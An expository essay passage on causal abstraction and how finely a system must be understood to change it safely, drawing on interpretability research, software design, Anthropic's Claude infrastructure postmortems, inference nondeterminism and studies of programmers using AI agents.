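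Testing on new inputs wouldn't be enough to detect these maps. In another experiment, Llama read short reviews of food or entertainment and judged whether they were positive. The researchers trained a map to make the topic control the verdict, then tested it on reviews with nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training. The intervention still made the intended verdict about 37 times more likely relative to the other one. New inputs can reveal that a map is only a lookup table, but here training had found two directions that also worked for new words.

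### An earlier dispute over unused directions

Researchers had already argued about a similar problem. *Parasite Features* recounts that Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed how an intervention could combine two directions. One separates inputs but has no effect on the output. The other is a "dormant" direction, which affects the output but normally stays the same across inputs. They called the result an interpretability illusion. They considered such an intervention misleading because it uses part of the network's null space, the set of directions along which changes have no effect on later computation.

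Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that using the null space is not necessarily a fault. A network's real representation of a variable may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so intervening on the whole representation will change those directions too. Geiger co-authored both the original paper and the reply.

*Parasite Features* argues instead against joining causally unrelated directions, whether or not either lies in the null space. In its case studies, the direction that separates the inputs may have a real use elsewhere in the model. The paper treats Makelov's illusions as a special case.

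This answers Wu's objection but requires a test for when two directions are unrelated. The paper offers two kinds of evidence: the properties are unrelated in the training data, or moving along one direction doesn't affect how the other controls the output. The first works well for gender and verb number because we already know English grammar. For a variable nobody understands yet, we would have to rely mostly on the second.

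### Moving a variable to another network

Even a correct match may not hold after a change of coordinates. Two networks trained on the same data can represent a concept differently, so an intervention found in one may not have the same meaning in the other. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) study this problem for concepts that each occupy a block of several coordinates.

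Two kinds of change provably preserve every constructive abstraction built on the blocks. We can re-describe the coordinates within a block in any invertible way, and we can rearrange coordinates as long as we keep track of which block each belongs to. Any other invertible change breaks at least one such abstraction, though it may preserve others.

The data-mix example shows what goes wrong when a change of variables mixes blocks. Suppose the amounts of reviewed and scraped code, a and b, are separate blocks, and we replace them with b and the total T = a + b. This loses no information, but setting a to 0 now means setting T equal to b instead of setting a variable to a fixed value. We also need both new variables to recover a. Zaghw and colleagues use a similar example with two binary variables.

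In a small experiment, researchers trained eleven networks to compress and reconstruct artificial data. Five were accurate enough to use, and interventions transferred from one of them to the other four with little loss of accuracy. The interventions were ambiguous because many settings of a block gave the concept the same value. The researchers chose the setting closest to the current one, but the high-level model didn't supply that rule.

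This work defines when a known abstraction carries over, but it doesn't explain how to find one. It assumes that researchers already know the blocks, the concepts and the correct match between them. If they start with a false match, such as one between gender and verb number, a safe change of coordinates will preserve that too. The experiment also used data designed to suit the networks.

### Testing the parts an explanation leaves out

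To compare ways of judging explanations, we need systems whose correct explanations we know. Méloux and colleagues built a benchmark of ten such systems, including a gas, a predator-prey population, a gene network, a transformer compiled from a simple program, and a simulated microprocessor. For each, they wrote a valid high-level explanation and several invalid ones, then tested whether over thirty metrics could distinguish the valid explanation from the invalid ones.

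The metrics fell into four groups. Observational metrics compare outputs under normal conditions, for example by mean squared error. Functional metrics compare how strongly outputs respond to inputs. Information-theoretic metrics include tests of whether someone can decode the high-level variables from low-level states. Causal metrics compare the effects of interventions. Only causal metrics reliably separated valid explanations from invalid ones, and only when the tests also changed parts of the system that the explanation left out.

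The data-mix example shows why those parts matter. Suppose the uneven rule holds, and someone proposes that the score is 40 + 10a, regardless of the scraped code. If every test changes the reviewed code and leaves the scraped code at 0, this explanation correctly predicts scores of 40, 50 and 60. If we also set the scraped code to 2, each score falls by 10. The explanation is wrong to treat scraped code as irrelevant, but the earlier tests didn't detect the error because they never varied the scraped code.

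Méloux and colleagues' new metric, the causal abstraction error, averages the gap between the high-level model's predictions and the system's behaviour over a random sample of interventions. Some of these interventions also assign random values to the variables that the high-level model leaves out. The high-level model has no matching change, so any effect these values have on the predicted variables adds to the error.

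In six controlled tests, each with a different hidden flaw, this metric detected every flaw. Versions that didn't change the left-out variables missed two. Interchange intervention accuracy, the standard measure in alignment searches, detected only two. It checks only the final output, so an explanation can get a perfect score while being wrong about the intermediate steps.

For most systems, 30 interventions were enough to distinguish a valid explanation from an invalid one. In the compiled transformers, an explanation that was wrong for one input in ten took about 25 interventions to reject reliably. The number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the error's rarity but depended little on the size of the network.

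Changing the left-out parts to random values can also push a system into states it would never reach on its own, which can make a valid explanation look worse. As a result, in one of the six tests, it took longer to identify the invalid explanation with the new metric than with the version without such changes.

The metric doesn't solve the problem of overly flexible maps. Méloux and colleagues made the maps for their valid explanations by hand, and they warn that someone could still design a complicated map that passes. The benchmark therefore supports testing interventions throughout a system, but it provides no way to decide which re-descriptions to allow before testing.

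### Neurons or directions?

Which mappings should count depends partly on how networks store information. Early work on causal abstraction in neural networks looked for variables in groups of neurons. Distributed alignment search looks for them in directions in activation space instead, partly because researchers had found many neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

Researchers disagree about whether neurons have any special status. Sutter and colleagues (2025) call most of the evidence for this indirect, such as unusually large activations in particular neurons. But they note that Andrej Karpathy showed in 2015 that a single neuron in a language model could carry meaningful information. Neurons that respond to several things may be less of a problem than they seem if most of them have one main function.

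Even then, a variable might not have its own neuron. It could depend on many neurons, each with one main function, and researchers might need to intervene along a direction in activation space to change the variable as a whole.

But restricting the search to individual neurons would rule out some false matches. In the gender example, suppose that verb number also has its own neuron. Copying the gender neuron from the woman's run to the man's doesn't affect the verb, because no later part of the model uses that neuron. Copying the number neuron, alone or with the gender neuron, also leaves the verb as "is", because both subjects are singular. Gender seems to control the verb only if we allow a coordinate that mixes the two neurons. The same restriction would also have hidden the match that Geiger and colleagues describe in the network trained to compare pairs, because that match appeared only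 after a rotation.

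## When can the layers below be ignored? Evidence from software

Programmers choose their high-level variables first and then build a system that behaves accordingly, whereas researchers have to look for the variables in a trained neural network because nobody chose them in advance. Someone who writes c = a + b doesn't need to know which transistors will hold the three numbers. Software is therefore useful for studying what makes a high-level description reliable, and what goes wrong when a lower layer does something the description leaves out.

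### Near-decomposability

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) gave an early account of when we can ignore detail. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. Each subsystem then behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends only on their aggregate behavior.

Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls, good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Suppose one room has two equal cubicles at 10 and 30 degrees, and an identical room has cubicles at 20 and 40 degrees. After a few hours, both cubicles in the first room are at about 20 degrees and both in the second are at about 30. After several days, the whole building is at about 25. Once the cubicles in each room have evened out, one thermometer per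 room is enough to predict later temperatures.

A room's average temperature is a high-level variable that can be realised in many ways. For example, two cubicles average 20 degrees if one is at 10 and the other at 30, or if both are at 20. The starting temperatures of the cubicles greatly affect a cubicle's temperature in the next few minutes, but hardly affect the building's temperature tomorrow. Whether we can ignore the cubicles therefore depends on how far ahead we want to predict.

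Simon acknowledged that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but thought that such systems were common in nature. *Simon on complexity* (2013) objects that the 1962 paper overlooks nonlinear systems, in which small initial differences can lead to large differences in outcome. In such a system, even a weak link between two parts can matter a lot. Programs are often like this, since one wrong bit can change which instruction runs next. Programmers therefore can't rely on interactions being weak and have to control what passes between the parts.

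### Information hiding

The computer scientist David Parnas proposed a way to do this in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), which compared two designs for a program that makes an index. The program takes lines of text, produces every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and lists the rotations alphabetically.

The conventional design has a module for each step of the process: input, rotation, alphabetising and output, with another to run them in order. In Parnas's design, each module hides a decision that someone might later want to change. For example, one module stores the lines, and the others can get a character only by calling a function with its line, word and position. Parnas called this principle information hiding. The table compares how far a change spreads in each design.

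| Decision that changes | One module per step | One module per hidden decision |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input module | Input module |
| Whether to keep all the lines in memory | Every module | Line storage |
| How to pack characters into memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Whether to store the rotations or only an index of them | Rotation, alphabetising and output | Rotation |
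| Whether to alphabetise everything at once | Alphabetising and output | Alphabetising |

Parnas noted that the two designs could produce identical machine code. They differ in the descriptions people use to understand and change the program. In the second design, someone can change how the program stores text while ignoring the rest of the program. This resembles a constructive abstraction, in which each low-level variable contributes to at most one high-level variable.

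Parnas warned that hiding decisions inside modules could make a program much slower if the modules constantly had to call one another. He wanted tools that would let people write modules separately and then combine them efficiently. Modern compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, do much of this combining. Most programmers never look at those instructions, so they also depend on the compiler being right.

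### An interface as a causal claim

An interface is the set of operations that a module offers to the rest of a program, and its contract specifies what those operations must do. We can read a contract as a claim of determinate effects. If a caller relies only on what the contract guarantees, any implementation that meets the contract should have the same effect on the caller's results, so programmers can replace one implementation with another.

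Suppose the software that fills the engineer's order for training data has a list of code units. Each is either reviewed or scraped and has a priority number. The software sorts the list by priority and takes the first two units. Here are two sorting routines in Python:

```python
units = [("reviewed", 1), ("reviewed", 2), ("scraped", 2)]

def sort_one(items):
    return sorted(items, key=lambda item: item[1])

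def sort_two(items):
    return sorted(reversed(items), key=lambda item: item[1])
```

The contract is to return the same items with lower priority numbers first. Both routines meet it, but they order ties differently. Python's built-in sort leaves equal items in the order it receives them, and the second routine reverses the list before sorting.

| Routine | Sorted list | First two units | Score, even rule | Score, uneven rule |
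|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sort_one` | reviewed 1, reviewed 2, scraped 2 | 2 reviewed | 60 | 60 |
| `sort_two` | reviewed 1, scraped 2, reviewed 2 | 1 reviewed, 1 scraped | 60 | 45 |

The two routines give the same result to a caller that only counts the units, and they get the same test score under the even rule. Under the uneven rule, replacing the first routine with the second lowers the score by 15 points, although neither routine contains a mistake. The contract has a determinate effect on the total, but its effect on the mix depends on which routine implements it.

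The engineer could fix this by adding to the contract that ties must stay in their original order, which would exclude the second routine. But a stricter contract leaves less room for later improvements. Parnas admitted that he had made one contract in the index program too strict. The rotation module's contract specified the order of the rotations, which callers didn't need to know, and this ruled out a version that produced them in alphabetical order from the start and made the alphabetising module unnecessary. A good contract therefore resembles a proportional cause, with as much detail as its callers need and no more. Whether a contract is good, like whether a cause is proportional, depends on which effects someone cares about.

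### Prediction and control without the level below

*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a system, even one that nobody designed, runs something like software if it has a causally closed level. At such a level, setting some high-level variables guarantees specific outcomes for others. In the paper's example, the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b, but not on the state of the electrons in the transistors that store them.

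Their formal definition of causal closure applies to a low-level process X that changes over time and a high-level process Z that summarises it. We group the possible histories of X, putting two together if they give the same probabilities for Z's possible futures. We then group the histories of Z by the same rule. The high level is causally closed if the two sets of groups match one to one. Z's history then contains all the information in X's history that helps predict Z's future.

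A second condition, informational closure, concerns prediction alone:

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z).

A high level is informationally closed when someone who knows its history can't predict its future any better by also learning the low-level history. The average room temperatures in Simon's building nearly meet this condition. Rosas and colleagues prove that the two kinds of closure are equivalent, which they call perhaps surprising because the informational condition seems weaker.

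Both conditions can hold at levels that aren't interesting. If part of a system is pure noise, that part is closed, because nothing in the low-level history helps to predict it. If a system contains two copies of the same process, each copy counts as a separate closed level. Rosas and colleagues therefore also compare what the levels compute. For each level, they build the simplest model that predicts its future, and they treat levels with the same model as equivalent. For noise, the model has only one state, so the level computes nothing.

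According to *Emergence* (2025), causal closure means that someone can control a system at the high level without any knowledge of the lower one. Rosas and colleagues state that this is true only if the low-level description includes everything relevant. Their definition of closure groups histories by what usually follows them, whereas causal feature learning groups states by what happens when someone sets them, and the two agree under that condition. If the description leaves something relevant out, closure is only a best guess about causes. A level could then pass the test for prediction and still give no control, just as a barometer reading predicts a storm but changing the reading doesn't affect the weather.

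### Three faults in the servers that run Claude

In August and September 2025, many users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. The models hadn't changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three overlapping faults in the software and servers that ran the models.

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aims to give users answers of the same quality whichever chip handles a request. This amounts to claiming that "send this request to Claude" has determinate effects on answer quality, with the chips and servers as its realisations. Each fault made a more specific version of this claim false.

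| High-level claim | Layer that broke it | How engineers traced it |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't matter which server receives a request | Routing: some short requests went to servers set up for very long ones | Complaints jumped on 29 August, after a routine change to how the system shared out requests, but engineers didn't connect the two at first |
| Speeding up the servers doesn't change the answers | Settings on servers with Google's chips | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and engineers reversed the change on 2 September |
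| The compiler preserves what the code does | The compiler for Google's chips | Engineers saw the effects in one model, Claude Haiku 3.5, then wrote a short program that reproduced the error and ran correctly on an ordinary processor |

The routing fault affected 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16 percent in the worst hour. Some users were affected repeatedly because, once one of their messages had gone to the wrong server, later ones tended to go there too. About 30 percent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

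The compiler fault has the longest history. Claude writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token, discarding the unlikely ones and picking at random from the rest. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find the most likely tokens. The method could make mistakes among the least likely tokens, which should hardly affect the answers. But for certain combinations of model settings and batch size (the number of requests the server processed together), it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token.

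Engineers had seen a similar symptom in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025, they found what they took to be the cause, a mismatch between steps that rounded numbers differently. They fixed it and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding the error in the approximate method. They would have needed to know about this second low-level cause of the symptom to judge whether removing the workaround was safe. The error also appeared and disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method, which was only slightly slower.

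Anthropic's evaluations did not detect these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Rare faults also barely change an average score. When 0.8 percent of requests were misrouted, a 10-point drop in the test score of each would have lowered the average by only 0.08 points. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Users' descriptions of specific problems helped the engineers narrow down the causes.

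InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a comment by Mike Hearn, who thought Anthropic should have tested at a finer grain. He noted an apparent absence of unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, and found that Anthropic planned simply to rely more on evaluations. Unit tests might have caught some of the errors, but they could easily have missed the compiler fault, which depended on the surrounding operations, and they wouldn't have detected requests going to the wrong servers. Anthropic's plans include running quality checks continuously on the live system, where routing errors occur.

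### One prompt, eighty answers

Language models have a setting called temperature that controls how randomly they choose each token. At a temperature of 0, the model always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt should always get the same answer. It often doesn't, and in September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained why.

Many engineers blamed the graphics chip's parallel cores. They thought the cores finished in a different order on each run, which changed the order in which the chip added numbers and so changed the rounding. To test this, the researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got exactly the same result every time. They then processed one row alone and in a batch of 2,048 rows. Each calculation was repeatable, but the row's result differed between the two.

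The cause was in the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip. In a large batch, each core can add up all the numbers for one request. In a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits one request's sum among several cores and combines their partial sums. This changes the order of the additions, which can change the total, as in the earlier rounding example. A server puts requests from different users into the same batch, so the batch size depends on how busy the server is.

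The researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". When the researchers replaced the kernels with ones that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

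Sending a prompt at temperature 0 is therefore an ambiguous intervention, because it doesn't specify the batch size. In this experiment, it determined the first 102 tokens but not the 103rd. The server was deterministic, since the same set of requests would always give the same set of answers, but a user doesn't know what other people are sending. The experiment also illustrates the objection to Simon, because a tiny rounding difference changed one token, and every later token depends on the ones before it.

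Unlike the faulty compiler, each kernel did what its contract required. It gave an acceptable approximation, and the contract didn't require the result to be the same for every batch size, just as the sorting contract didn't specify the order of ties. Software that makes the stricter guarantee is slower. In a test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software and 42 seconds with an improved version of the deterministic one. Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, instead reduce the rounding by storing the model's weights in a compact 16-bit format but doing all the arithmetic in 32 bits.

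Most people asking a model about Feynman can ignore whether it says "Queens, New York" or "New York City". But the kind of numerical disagreement that causes this difference can also ruin a reinforcement learning run, so someone training a model that way may not be able to ignore it.

### A transistor for Donkey Kong

The batching researchers knew which low-level parts to test, but intervening on low-level parts is much less useful when we don't know how they are organised. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied a simulation of the chip in an early Atari games console as if it were a brain. The simulation ran the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and recorded the state of all 3,510 transistors.

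In one experiment, they disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each of the three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. A neuroscientist who found that removing some part stopped only Donkey Kong might conclude that the part was specialised for Donkey Kong.

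On the interventionist account, disabling such a transistor does stop Donkey Kong. But the transistor has no special connection with the game. It helps perform a simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, that Donkey Kong happens to need in order to start. Jonas and Kording doubt that the pattern would extend to other games. A better description would refer to adders and registers, which are groups of transistors, but disabling one transistor at a time doesn't reveal those groups.

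They suggest that the experiment would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation instead of running whole games. They also mention a demanding standard for understanding part of a system, which is to describe its inputs, its outputs and how it turns one into the other accurately enough that an artificial replacement would work. An interface contract is supposed to make this possible. Engineers can replace an adder because they know its contract, but someone with only a list of 3,510 transistors doesn't know where the adder begins and ends.

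### Checking code that AI writes

AI can write programs with modules and interfaces, as human programmers do, but it's possible that no one has read the code behind them. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This figure doesn't measure how closely people looked at the code, since steering could mean anything from a one-sentence request to detailed corrections.

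Interfaces let people check code without reading all of it. If an AI system writes a new sorting routine, a programmer can run it on many lists and check that each result meets the contract. But if none of those lists contains a tie, `sort_one` and `sort_two` will give identical results. The programmer will discover the difference only by testing ties, reading the code or noticing that the training mix has changed.

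Checking modules separately also saves a lot of work, as another of Simon's examples shows. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a thief trying combinations at random would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the thief needs only about 500. Tests of separate modules are like the clicks, but they help less when each module works correctly on its own and the fault lies in how they interact.

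A fault of this kind affected Claude Code in 2026. In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described three changes that had made the tool worse. Anthropic first confirmed that the layer that runs the models was working normally, so its engineers could concentrate on the product built on top of it. Anthropic doesn't say in the update how much of the code AI had written, so the update is evidence about methods of checking code rather than the quality of AI's programming.

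One of the changes was meant to make it cheaper to resume a conversation after a break. The specification was simple. If a user had been away for more than an hour, the software should delete the model's old reasoning once. Instead, it deleted the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude no longer had its reasons for earlier decisions and began to repeat itself. The change had passed human and AI reviews, tests of individual parts and the whole product, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The fault appeared only after a long break and involved three parts of the system. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause.

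In another change, engineers instructed Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool uses and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of tests showed no loss of quality. After users complained, engineers ran a wider set of tests while removing lines from Claude's instructions to see what each one did. One test showed that the new line caused a 3 percent drop. Removing lines resembles disabling transistors one at a time, but it was more informative because the engineers already knew what each line was supposed to do.

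The third change reduced how long Claude reasoned by default. Anthropic's engineers knew from tests that answers would be slightly worse and waits much shorter, but they misjudged how much this would matter to users. Many preferred to wait longer for better answers.

Anthropic later gave the code containing the deletion fault to two of its models for review. Claude Opus 4.7 found the fault when it could also see related code in other repositories (separate collections of code), but Claude Opus 4.6 did not find it. Because this was a single fault that engineers had already identified, the result is weak evidence of how often either model would find an unknown one. But it suggests that a reviewer who sees only the changed module may lack the information needed to judge the change.

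## How finely must someone know a system to change it safely?

Seeing more of the code can help a reviewer, but nobody can know everything about a large system. We can't say how much knowledge is enough until we fix four things:

- the changes the person may make
- the effects that matter
- the error we can tolerate in predicting those effects
- the conditions of use, which determine the low-level states the system may produce

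How much the engineer in the data-mix example has to know depends on whether the engineer chooses the exact mix of code or orders a total and lets software fill the order. It also depends on whether the score is the only effect that matters, whether a prediction within 5 points is good enough, and whether the only supplier sells reviewed and scraped code in equal amounts or separately.

Once we have fixed all four, we can define the sufficient grain as the grain of the coarsest description that predicts the effects that matter, within the tolerated error, for every realisation the system may produce.

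This criterion combines earlier ideas. The requirement that a prediction hold for every realisation comes from Spirtes and Scheines's work on ambiguous interventions. The preference for the coarsest description comes from causal feature learning and from Fang and Zhang. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* evaluated high-level models against a list of allowed interventions, and Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern added a tolerance for error. The point that causal laws alone don't determine which possibilities to consider comes from the sceptics.

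### Adding a safety effect

Suppose that the even rule holds, that the engineer may end up with any of the nine mixes, and that the score must be exactly right. The sufficient grain is then the total, which has five values. Now suppose that a model also repeats passwords from scraped code if it was trained on two units of that code, but never if it was trained on less. This leak depends only on whether b, the number of units of scraped code, is 2.

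| Total | Classes if only the score matters | Classes if the leak matters too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 0) with (0, 1) | (1, 0) with (0, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 0) with (1, 1) and (0, 2) | (2, 0) with (1, 1); (0, 2) alone |
| 3 | (2, 1) with (1, 2) | (2, 1) alone; (1, 2) alone |
| 4 | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |

The engineer now has to distinguish seven classes instead of five. Under the uneven rule, the score alone requires seven classes, and adding the leak raises the number to nine, so each mix has its own class.

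Adding an effect can never make the sufficient grain coarser. Two mixes belong in the same class only if they match on every effect that matters, so mixes with different scores stay in different classes. A new effect splits a class if the mixes in it differ on that effect, and otherwise leaves the class unchanged. Here the cost of storing the code might depend only on the total, in which case adding that cost as an effect would not change the classes.

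Tolerance works in the other direction. The table gives the smallest number of classes that is enough for each purpose under the even rule.

| What the engineer needs to predict | Classes |
|---|---|
| Whether the model leaks passwords | 2 |
| The score to within 5 points | 3 |
| The score to within 5 points, and the leak | 4 |
| The exact score | 5 |
| The exact score and the leak | 7 |

To predict the score within 5 points, the engineer can group totals of 0 and 1 (predicting 45), group totals of 2 and 3 (predicting 65), and keep 4 separate. Keeping 0 separate and grouping 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 works equally well. So when we tolerate some error, there may be several coarsest descriptions, and the criterion doesn't determine which to use.

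### Rare harms

Suppose the software that fills orders for two units sends nothing but scraped code in one of every 1,000 orders. An engineer who knows only the total predicts that the model won't leak, and is right 99.9 percent of the time. Knowing the total is enough if we can tolerate an average error of 1 percent, but a company that places 10,000 such orders should expect about ten leaks.

Testing may not reveal the risk of a leak. If the engineer places 100 trial orders, there is a 90 percent chance that none leads to a leak. The engineer would need to place about 3,000 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a leak.

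For a harm like this, the tolerance should apply to the worst-case error, which is just as large when the harmful mix is rare. The engineer then has to track a mix that almost never occurs. It may be easier to change the system than to learn more about it. If the software never sends more than one unit of scraped code, none of the remaining mixes causes a leak, and knowing the total is enough again.

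### Starting from the cause

Engineers often already have a control, such as an order form that accepts only a total, and want to know what they can use it for. In *Proportionality and the Effect-of-Cause Question*, Eberhardt, Fang and Zhang (2024) ask how finely to describe an effect when the cause is given. Their answer mirrors proportionality. We should consider only descriptions of the effect for which the cause is determinate, and prefer the most detailed of them. If we ask what a scarlet target makes Sophie do, "peck" is a better answer than "touch", because scarlet is enough for both and pecking is more specific.

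The data-mix example shows that the most detailed determinate effect can be worthless. We can rewrite the uneven rule as

score = 40 + 10T − 15b.

An engineer who sets only the total therefore knows only the remainder when the score is divided by 15. A total of 2, for example, can give a score of 60, 45 or 30, all of which leave a remainder of 0. The total has a determinate effect on this remainder, but no engineer wants to control it.

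Under the even rule, the total is more useful because it determines the score and also helps the engineer judge the risk of a leak. Totals of 0 and 1 never cause a leak, 2 and 3 might, and 4 always does. Someone who can set only the total can still safely order one unit.

There isn't always a single best description of the effect. In one of Eberhardt and colleagues' examples, a value of the cause has two realisations. One gives four outcomes probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and the other gives them 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. Merging the first outcome with the second and the third with the fourth gives each pair a probability of 0.5 under both realisations. So does merging the first with the third and the second with the fourth. Neither description is finer than the other, so someone has to say which outcomes matter.

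Another suggestion is to merge outcomes when the cause doesn't affect their relative frequency. Suppose a setting changes how often a server fails, but whatever the setting, two-thirds of failures are crashes and the rest are freezes. Separating crashes from freezes gives the engineer no extra control. The distinction may still matter for safety. If only crashes destroy data, the engineer needs to know how common they are before deciding whether to change the setting.

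### What people can measure

Changing a system safely may require finer detail than the engineer can observe. Rice (2024) argues in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* that scientists usually choose from the few variables for which they have data, methods and computing power, a constraint he calls the "tyranny of availability".

His main example is a model of how a fatal disease spreads among mule deer. Deer move slowly through land with food and shelter and quickly through poor land, so an average over the whole region would hide important differences. Modelling every small patch was impractical, so Martha Garlick and colleagues averaged over blocks of 30 by 30 kilometres, because the available data on the deer's movements came at that scale. Their model simulated a year in 3.85 seconds, while a model without this averaging took 45 hours and gave similar results.

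Rice lists five rules of thumb for choosing variables. Modellers should choose variables that available techniques require, that have worked on similar problems, that connect with models at other scales, that they can compare with data, and that save computing time. He thinks these rules, unlike Woodward's criteria, which include having unambiguous effects, apply even to models that aren't meant to be causal. But he warns that variables chosen this way are only the best of those available, not necessarily the best for explaining something.

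When safety is at stake, the fact that a total is easy to measure is also no reason to think it is sufficient. Garlick's team could compare the coarse model with a slower, finer one, but an engineer whose records contain only totals can't check whether the mix matters. If the leak matters, that engineer can start recording the mix or stop ordering more than one unit.

### What people choose to remember

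More detail is also harder to remember. Kinney and Lombrozo use this point against Woodward in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*. Suppose that one brand of cigarettes is slightly more likely than others to cause lung cancer. A variable that records the brand gives more information about cancer, so Woodward's criterion favours it. But someone who wants to avoid cancer should avoid every brand, and needs to know only whether a person smokes.

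Woodward didn't want proportionality to depend on the interests of particular people. He replied that he had been thinking of coarse variables that preserve almost all the relevant information. The sufficient grain, as in Kinney and Lombrozo's account, depends on a person's purposes, which determine which effects matter and how much error is acceptable. Once those are settled, whether a description is sufficient is a matter of fact.

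In *Building compressed causal models of the world*, Kinney and Lombrozo (2024) measure the loss from using a coarse description by how much better someone could do, on average, by making decisions with the finer one. Suppose the engineer sees each order before training and can cancel it. A run without a leak scores 1 point, a run with a leak loses 10, and a cancelled run scores 0. The even rule holds, and all nine mixes are equally likely.

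- If the engineer sees the mix, the six safe mixes go ahead and the average gain is 6/9 of a point.
- If the engineer sees only the total, it is worth running only totals of 0 and 1, which cover three mixes, and the average gain is 3/9.

The coarse description therefore costs the engineer a third of a point per order. If the leak didn't matter, it would cost nothing.

This measure is an average, so a rare harm has little effect on it unless the harm is very severe. With one leaking order in 1,000 and the same point values, knowing the mix of a two-unit order is worth only 0.01 points. If a leak loses a million points, an engineer who sees only the total should cancel every two-unit order, and knowing the mix is worth 0.999 points. Like the average error, this measure requires a good estimate of how often leaks occur.

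Kinney and Lombrozo tested their theory in six experiments with more than 2,300 people. In the first, 450 people read about invented experiments, such as one on an insect that can develop blue wings. In a warm, dry tank, 70 percent of the insects developed them, and in a cold tank, 1 percent did. In a warm, humid tank, 70, 85 or 98 percent did, depending on which version the participant read. Participants then rated how good various claims would be in a summary, including the claim that a warm tank causes blue wings and the claim that a warm, humid tank does.

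When humidity made no difference, 36 percent of people rated the coarse claim above the detailed one. This fell to 21 percent when the figure for humid tanks was 85, and to 10 percent when it was 98. In a second experiment, where people rated the coarse claim before seeing the others, the share fell similarly, from 39 to 2 percent. Average ratings were higher for the coarse claim when it lost no information, and higher for the detailed claim when the coarse one lost a lot. In a third experiment, people's ratings followed the amount of information lost rather than how much each cause raised the probability of the effect, which Lien and Cheng's earlier theory emphasises.

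The fourth experiment changed the decision and kept the data the same. Participants chose headache medicines for a pharmacy. One type of an ingredient helped 70 percent of patients, and another type helped 85 or 98 percent, depending on which version the participant saw. When the pharmacy wanted medicines that helped at least half of patients, both types qualified, and people rated "the ingredient works" about as highly as a claim naming the better type. When it wanted at least 80 percent, only the better type qualified, and people preferred the claim that named it. The experimenters excluded more people for failing comprehension checks than they kept, but found similar results when they included everyone.

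In the fifth experiment, 400 people described what they had learned in their own words, and they were more likely to lump the two types together when the difference didn't affect their decision. In the sixth, 202 people playing a game could buy one of two note cards about healing plants. Most chose the detailed card when both cost 100 coins. When the detailed card cost 120, more people chose the less detailed one, especially if the plants it lumped together had similar strengths. A second version of this experiment confirmed the effect of price but not of how similar the plants' strengths were.

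These experiments tested what people prefer to say or store, not whether their choices kept anyone safe. The results suggest that people drop details that don't affect their current decision, which is efficient until they face a different one. *Constructing Causal Stories* (2026) reports three further experiments in which people misremembered what had happened. It attributes the errors to people building causal models around information relevant to their goals. An engineer who learned the data-mix system by trying to raise scores may not remember which mixes contained two units of scraped code.

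### Programmers who know less about their code

Researchers could directly test how much programmers need to know about a system by teaching some of them more about it than others, then asking them all to change it. In recent studies, researchers have instead given people different tools and measured how much they understood afterwards.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked 54 computer science students to build a browser game. Half used an agent that edited their code. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored much lower on questions about their own code.

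Everyone then had 20 minutes to add features with only the chatbot's help. The students who had used the agent did slightly better, but they did worse after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version. Balepur and colleagues conclude that the agent gave students better code to start from but left them less able to extend it. The agent used GPT-4.1, so the results may differ with current models.

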